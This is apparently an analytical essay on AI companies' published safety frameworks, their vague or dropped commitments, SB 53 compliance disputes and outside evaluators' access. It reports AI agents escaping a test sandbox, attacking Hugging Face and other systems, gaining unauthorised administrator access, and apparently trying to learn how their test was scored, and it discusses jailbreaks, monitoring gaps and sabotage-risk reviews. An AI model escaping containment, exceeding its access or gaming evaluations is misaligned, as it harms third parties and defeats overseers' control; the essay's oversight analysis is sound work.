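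Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy, and they remain in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the total risk to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation hadn't arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

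Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own measures are at least as good.

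These promises don't cover the situation that people worry about most, in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one of them is careless. That situation is also likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) himself refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Both promises also cover only models that can automate AI research, so neither would apply to a model that could help experts develop a new pandemic weapon but couldn't do that research. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an outsider can't predict much from that.

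Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change in policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle, though he expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

Anthropic's reason is a good argument against promising to pause unconditionally. It doesn't answer the complaint about broken promises, because competitors were an obvious problem in 2023 too, and the company could have made the original pledge conditional. Still, that pledge was less precise than it sounded. It stated clearly what Anthropic would do if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic decided what counted as adequate.

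#### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a published list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals on which it will "openly grade" its progress, rather than hard commitments. The company can change the goals, but says it will try not to make one easier just because it is failing to reach it.

Some of the goals are more precise than anything in most frameworks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a February 2026 goal about jailbreaks. The company pays outside hackers to find ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method that would match or beat all the hackers combined by 1 January 2027. It promised a report comparing the two, and said it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

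In October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of hackers in the rewards programmes on biological weapons that it ran between April and September. An outsider could have predicted what Anthropic would do and by when. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the test was whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the hackers', which leaves room for a generous judgement.

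Other goals have been much easier to meet. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done this by April, and it then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. This is a sensible way to use a roadmap, but it means that counting completed goals doesn't show much about how much safer the company has become.

#### Risk Reports

Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover what the company's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

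Anthropic must say where its practices have departed from those in its previous report and where it has missed its Roadmap goals. This is the most useful requirement for predictability. The company must also admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are no safer.

The reports still fall some way short of SaferAI's method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says in its section headings that the expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that a severe, hidden form of it is "very unlikely". Most frameworks lack such conclusions about the size of a risk. But Anthropic's policy doesn't set a maximum risk in advance, so nobody can say which conclusion would have stopped a release.

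A new grade for Anthropic could be higher or lower. Anthropic earned 100% for saying how often it would test its models, because the version graded set both a time limit and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Version 3.4 has no computing trigger. But it lets outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information, and all twelve companies had scored zero on a similar criterion.

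Anthropic may already have had to apply the new rules. In November 2026 it said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing to build AI that can build itself. If the activation means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, the promises about competitors could now matter in practice.

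### The case for vagueness

Companies have respectable reasons for avoiding precise commitments. Microsoft says it defines its thresholds in words instead of numbers because the methods for assessing these risks are still new. A company that sets a numerical threshold too early may hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company concluded that this pushed its staff to test often when they should have been working on better tests. The policy also required a safety margin, so that testers would notice a dangerous ability before a model six times larger had it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because nobody could predict abilities that accurately.

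Its threshold for automated AI research is an even better example. Under the current wording, one way a model can cross it is if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, probably because of AI's own contribution. Version 3.0 didn't make clear whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, which could be very different. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together makes AI training nine times more effective. At double that rate, training would become 81 times more effective in a year.

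In July Anthropic clarified the threshold again. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The tools would then have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because progress wouldn't be speeding up. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is evidence that precise wording is hard to get right the first time. Companies should still try, because readers noticed the ambiguity only after Anthropic had written something definite enough to question. If Anthropic had promised to act when AI research becomes "very fast", readers would not have noticed the same confusion.

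SaferAI points out that frameworks can help a company learn how to manage risk and can also let outsiders hold it to account. Vague language suits a company that is still learning and needs to be able to change its mind, but it doesn't suit accountability, which laws such as SB 53 increasingly rely on frameworks to provide.

### Change logs

A company can keep both precision and the freedom to adapt if it publishes a dated log of every change, with reasons. An entry might read:

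"1 March: We raised the cyber threshold from two successes in 20 attempts to four. Half of the earlier successes came from a mistake in our test network, which we have fixed. The model we are now testing scored three."

The first two sentences give the change and the reason for it. The third matters most because readers learn from it that the company has just changed the threshold so that its own model no longer crosses it. The reason may still be good, but readers know to examine it carefully. xAI would have had to mention Grok 4 in an entry like this.

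Anthropic comes closest to this practice. It dates each version, explains most changes and promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. It also posts copies of many versions with the changes marked. The page has no marked copy of version 3.0, which is understandable for a complete rewrite but makes the most important change the hardest to trace line by line.

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to the documents it covers, which should end completely unexplained revisions. But they don't have to say whether one of their own models prompted the change, and a lawyer could probably write a justification that reveals very little.

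Companies could also separate the parts of a framework that should rarely change from those that have to. The risk tolerance, meaning how many deaths a company is willing to risk, shouldn't depend on which tests are in use, so it could stay the same for years. The tests could change every few months, with each change recorded in the log. To reduce the temptation to loosen a threshold at the last minute, the company could promise not to apply a looser threshold to any model it has already started testing.

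A company can keep a log and still weaken its promises. Anthropic, for example, ended its pause pledge and explained the decision at length.

### Would more precision change what companies do?

A company will probably behave better if others can catch it breaking a promise, but there is little direct evidence of this for AI frameworks. SaferAI suggests comparing what companies commit to with what they do, using interviews, case studies and the companies' published reports on their models.

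A simple comparison of companies with precise and vague frameworks could mislead in two ways. Companies that are already careful may write more precise frameworks, in which case the wording did not make them careful. It is also easier to tell when a company has broken a precise promise. A company that promises tests every three months can miss the deadline by a day, but a promise to test "regularly" sets no deadline. Counting broken promises might therefore make the more precise company look worse.

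A better approach is to study what happens when a company changes its wording. Suppose three companies replace "regular" safety tests with tests every six months, and three similar companies don't. Researchers could compare how often each of the six tested its models in the two years before the change and the two years after. If the first three began to test more often and the others didn't, the wording probably helped. The researchers would need dated internal records, which an auditor could get access to more easily than an academic could.

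Predictability is easier to study. Researchers could give experienced forecasters a company's framework and the test results for a new model, and ask whether the company will release the model, restrict it or hold it back. A second group would get the same test results without the framework. If the first group's predictions were no more accurate, the framework would not have helped them predict the decision. Researchers could start now and repeat this for several companies at each major release, without any confidential information.

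## Whether companies follow what they publish

Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's work to tell whether it has kept its promises. The public evidence consists of one broad study of an earlier set of promises, a few disputes over particular clauses, and a lawsuit filed only weeks ago. Most of the disputes involve OpenAI.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. These commitments cover more subjects than a typical framework, but in much less detail. They are old enough for researchers to check what companies did about them.

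*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) found the same pattern. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise about weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

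A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently gave all 480 scores. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They may have been more careful than the others, or they may just have had more staff to write about their work.

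Companies averaged 92% for watermarking and other ways of tracing content. That average is inflated because half of them didn't make models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues generally gave them the points anyway. The eight that did averaged about 84%, which is still high.

Companies averaged only 17% on the security of model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the other five earned at most two of the three points. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but those scores can't produce an average above 21%.

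A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only what companies had published, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. A company gains little by hiding its watermarks, but it has good reasons not to publish details of its security that could help thieves. Some of the gap between 92% and 17% would therefore appear even if companies had kept both promises equally well. Publishing nothing is harder to defend, because for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published evidence.

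The scores could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got a point for reporting what its model could do, but they would probably have done this anyway to attract customers, so the study can't show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

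Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the commitments. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done to meet it.

### A promise of outside audits

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the results of its dangerous-capability tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the April 2025 version dropped this promise, and argues that the company had ignored it while it was in force. Under the new version, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available.

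The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI, but the change in wording is easy to confirm. At the time, no law required the company to follow its framework, so it could replace the promise without legal consequence. Under SB 53, a large developer that promised an audit but didn't arrange one could face a penalty for the period before it changed the text.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of that duty came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch that the company treated as High in cyber ability. OpenAI wasn't sure that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

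OpenAI's framework requires a model rated High for cyber capability to have safeguards against misuse and, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. The latter address, for example, a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. A model that misbehaves while in use inside OpenAI could interfere with the company's own systems.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest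 about it.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it. In the system card, it admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

#### What the clause requires

The relevant table in the framework describes each risk in one column and gives the required safeguards in another. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column, where the company explains that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that contain and monitor it. The safeguards column requires the safeguards without mentioning autonomy.

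Taken literally, this favours the Midas Project. But OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it, which arises only when a model has both abilities. Another table in the framework gives this argument some support, because its entry on long-range autonomy lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" if a model is also High in a tracked category.

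The framework accepts proof that a model can't act autonomously as one way of showing that it is safe from misalignment. It could therefore be read as always requiring OpenAI to show that a High cyber model is safe from misalignment, but allowing it to do so by proving that the model lacks autonomy. Neither side seems to have relied on this reading.

| Reading of the clause | What OpenAI had to do | Did it do so? |
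|---|---|---|
| Every High cyber model needs misalignment safeguards | Have them in place before using the model widely inside the company | Apparently not |
| Only a High cyber model with long-range autonomy needs them | Nothing more, unless the model had that ability | Probably, though its tests for autonomy were weak |
| Every High cyber model needs them, but lack of autonomy can satisfy the requirement | Make a good case that the model lacked autonomy | Unclear |

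The first answer is "apparently not" because OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. By its own account, it had monitored its models' behavior inside the company for five months, but only asynchronously, so it couldn't rely on the monitoring to stop a harmful action in time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the clause applied, and much less about what OpenAI had done.

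Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But the critic's 2025 post had already called this part of the framework confusing. The critic thought High cyber ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but also considered a reading close to OpenAI's. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse its release. OpenAI also had most of a year to fix the wording after an outsider publicly questioned it.

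#### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence of this and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But it admitted it had no robust tests for the ability and was relying on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The system card's other results are mixed. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, and the model solved none. But it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Government testers at CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

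OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cyber ability and autonomy differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cyber ability, so it assumed that it was. It couldn't measure autonomy reliably either, but it assumed the model fell short. The framework may have allowed this, since it sets no threshold for autonomy. The choice is still odd, because OpenAI says the danger depends on both abilities. The two also overlap, since a model can reach the High cyber level by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

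The Midas Project's reading of the clause is the better one, but the case isn't strong enough to be confident that a court would agree. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has not publicly taken a side. His office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or official finding over this release seems to have followed.

#### A clause that is harder to break

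The same release shows why the misuse safeguards caused less trouble for OpenAI. OpenAI's standard is that they should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one round of testing, people spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the filter that screens requests and answers. They found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six dangerous requests they had been given. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries.

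OpenAI considered these results and concluded that the remaining risk was low enough, partly because it could still detect and ban the people responsible. That may well be right, but the word "sufficiently" lets OpenAI decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the misalignment clause was specific enough for a watchdog to compare it with the company's actions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. METR has since investigated the agents' behaviour.

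Fortune (2026) reported that some experts soon questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use, which were at the centre of the February dispute. OpenAI's earlier defence looks weaker this time. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A group of agents that attacks another company for more than two days without anyone telling it to seems to fit that definition.

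OpenAI could still argue that the clause didn't apply, because it covers "large-scale internal deployment" and the agents were taking part in a test. If a court accepted that, the clause would cover a model while OpenAI's staff were using it for their work but not during an evaluation. OpenAI could also say that it had safeguards and that they failed. That wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, although it would have to explain why it had thought the safeguards were good enough.

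The attack also makes the February system card look more important. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that a capable, autonomous model might bypass its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Ten months later, it disclosed in the system card that its internal monitoring couldn't reliably prevent harm. The July models were different and OpenAI may have improved its monitoring by then, so the system card doesn't prove that the same weakness remained. But anyone who read both documents would have had reason to ask whether OpenAI could stop a model that bypassed its sandbox.

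#### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to isolate its tests better and intervene faster when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI also wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and have testers attack them.

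One of OpenAI's reasons for the pause concerned the framework's Critical level for cyber abilities. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The pause is some evidence that the framework affects what the company does, even when following it is expensive. But the pause covered only one kind of training, and to judge whether OpenAI fully kept its promise, outsiders would need to know when it settled on its safeguards.

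OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level in September under the old version. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so it broke no promise, but it was handling its most dangerous model yet under a framework that had left the details for later.

### The states investigate

Other states acted before California went to court. In a letter of 4 August on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), attorneys general from several states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was really isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that wanted an explanation from the company.

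California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state is seeking civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

Its central allegation is that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant monitoring, in environments secure enough to contain them. The California Attorney General argues that these statements were misleading because OpenAI kept testing despite signs that its safeguards weren't good enough. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored evidence that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers.

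The state also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern, that OpenAI's agents have since attacked or gained unauthorised access to other targets, including a foreign government's health databases, and that a group of them gained administrator-level access to important systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of losing control, since a brief connection to the wrong website and a two-day attack could each count once.

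No court has tested any of these allegations at trial. Johnson asked OpenAI for comment on the day the state filed the suit (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026), but the company doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. OpenAI had called the attack a warning shot before the state sued, so that description isn't a response to the legal claims.

#### Is this a case about the framework?

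The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework. Those policies could be the framework or security rules that OpenAI has never published.

California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could still use it to bring a claim based on SB 53 without citing SB 53 in the caption. It is therefore unclear whether the state is accusing OpenAI of breaking its framework in a way that violates SB 53.

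The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's penalties are modest, while a successful nuisance claim could lead a judge to order OpenAI to make its testing safer. The state also wouldn't have to argue about what "in conjunction with" means, because attacking another company's computers is a problem whatever OpenAI wrote in its framework.

If the case is decided mainly on nuisance, however, it will do little to settle whether published frameworks are binding. The claim that OpenAI misled people is more relevant because it depends on what the company told the public. Even that claim might be based on blog posts and system cards instead of the framework.

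### How the alleged breaches came to light

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the best example of disclosure working as its supporters hope. Without a leak or subpoena, the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the company's system card for the model, and journalists and other experts could check the comparison. Outsiders needed the framework to have a clause to cite, and the system card to know that OpenAI considered its internal monitoring inadequate for a safeguards report.

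Published documents were much less useful in July. The system card had disclosed that monitoring was limited, but no public document could have shown that agents were escaping. The victim discovered the attack, and the figure of 80 incidents became public through the state's investigation. Companies have sometimes disclosed incidents themselves, as Anthropic did when its models got into three outside organisations' systems, but only when they noticed the problem and were willing to admit it.

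California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as protecting other companies' security, and a court may have to decide how much it must hand over.

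These cases don't show that OpenAI keeps its promises less often than its rivals do. It had the highest score in the White House study, and it published the admission about monitoring that its critics used against it. Rivals that publish less give their critics less to compare. We also hear about alleged breaches far more often than about kept promises, so nobody can estimate how common breaches are.

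There is evidence that companies follow their frameworks at least some of the time. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level. But when a clause is unclear, the company decides what it means, and no regulator or court has yet publicly overruled a company's interpretation.

### What would show that a framework binds

The clearest test would be a judgment in an SB 53 case against a company accused of breaking a disputed clause of its own framework. The judge's interpretation of the clause would matter more than the size of the penalty. If a judge in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute read the clause as an ordinary informed reader would, companies would have to follow their published text until they changed it. If the judge instead accepted OpenAI's later explanation of what it had intended, a company could escape many of its promises by clarifying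 them on the day it released a model.

A judge could also decide that the clause was too vague to enforce. OpenAI would win, but lawmakers would learn that a duty to follow a framework has little effect unless the law also requires precise wording. New York's demand for detail might then prove useful.

The current lawsuit could decide whether OpenAI's published assurances about testing and monitoring were misleading. If the court holds the company liable for them, safety promises could become enforceable in California even when they appear outside the document that SB 53 requires, including in voluntary policies. An order requiring OpenAI to follow specific parts of the Preparedness Framework would go further.

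A settlement would be harder to interpret. If OpenAI paid a penalty without admitting anything, other companies might conclude only that they should avoid attacking their neighbours. If it agreed to adopt specific safeguards and let the state check them, the settlement could constrain OpenAI more than its framework has. It still wouldn't establish what any other company's framework requires.

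## How outsiders could check a framework

Outsiders need evidence of what a company did to check whether it kept its promises, and the company holds most of that evidence. They can find vague clauses and deleted promises by reading the published text, but they need records, interviews or on-site access to find out whether staff ran a test properly.

### What each level of access can confirm

Anyone can read a published framework and compare it with any earlier versions they can find. Doing so can confirm that a company made a promise, reworded it or dropped it without explanation, but not that the company kept its promise.

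System cards add the company's own account of its tests. A reader can check whether the company claims to have done what it promised, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the reader has to trust the reported results and can't tell whether the company left out a test that went badly.

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it. Researchers can confirm claims about the safeguards ordinary users meet, such as how often the model refuses to help with an attack. They can't confirm that the model is below a capability threshold, because refusals hide what it can do. They also can't test models that the company uses only internally. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, considers this a serious gap. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging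 Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it.

Some companies let outsiders test a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. This is the best way to check a claim about dangerous abilities without seeing the company's records. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Outsiders can also test the safeguards by attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex confirmed that a skilled attacker could get past the filter, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI was right to call the remaining risk low, because that depended partly on whether the company would catch the attacker afterwards.

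A reviewer who can read internal records and interview staff can check how the company ran its tests and compare its private conclusions with its public ones. However, the company usually chooses which records the reviewer sees, and the reviewer may not know to ask for a file that nobody has mentioned.

Examiners who work inside the company can follow decisions as staff make them, check that monitoring runs every day, and ask about conversations they overhear. But a small team will miss a lot. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

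Even with unlimited access, outsiders could not confirm some claims. Methods for measuring loss of control are still unsettled, so an examiner can confirm that a company ran its chosen test but not that the test works. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

### What reviewers with internal access have found

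METR has published most of the reviews that draw on internal evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read drafts with and without redactions, received written answers to their questions and interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR was reviewing the company's argument, which is a narrower job than investigating the risk from scratch. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument can find flaws in it, but is less likely to notice a danger the company never considered.

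The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR assessed a February version and a revised March version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion, which could still have been right. This is some evidence that METR is willing to disagree in public with a company whose cooperation it needs.

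Reviews of one company's reports can't show how that company compares with others. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might escape control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the text points out every redaction by the companies that mattered to the report's conclusions.

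METR has also investigated an incident after it happened. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that METR reported on the Hugging Face attack in August with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Nobody could have worked this out from a framework or system card. But METR called its investigation "brief", and investigating one known failure can't show how many others the company missed.

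### Following one clause through every level

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good example because outsiders have now examined it with several kinds of access. A model can cross this threshold if AI helps to double the normal pace of progress.

Someone reading the policy and its marked-up versions would learn how Anthropic defines a doubling, but nothing about the actual rate.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was approaching the threshold but hadn't crossed it.

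Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and that its pace didn't otherwise change. But Anthropic also had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders with early access to those models could have spotted the acceleration, but they couldn't have told whether AI, extra staff or more computing power had caused it.

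METR could look for the cause of Anthropic's faster AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the question, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

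METR's staff also read the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private text that one indicator implied an increase of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

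Internal access therefore changed the apparent answer from "not yet" to "plausibly". The answer wasn't a definite yes, partly because the estimates were uncertain and partly because the clause is still ambiguous. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could depend on whether the company counts the whole increase or only AI's share.

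The example also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on interviews alone. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Personal productivity isn't the same as a company's overall progress, so someone who heard only that figure might badly overestimate the company's progress.

An examiner inside Anthropic couldn't have removed the ambiguity either, but could have found out when staff first saw figures close to two, who discussed them, and why the public wording was more confident than the private.

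### Have the companies let evaluators in?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have started, but Anthropic has come much closer to fulfilling its promise.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The six evaluators have office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

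Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an outside check.

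Apollo and Transluce have published the terms of their pilots with OpenAI in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

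| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods; only employees OpenAI has approved | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
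| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions, plus limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Scope, access and other limitations | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and the effect |

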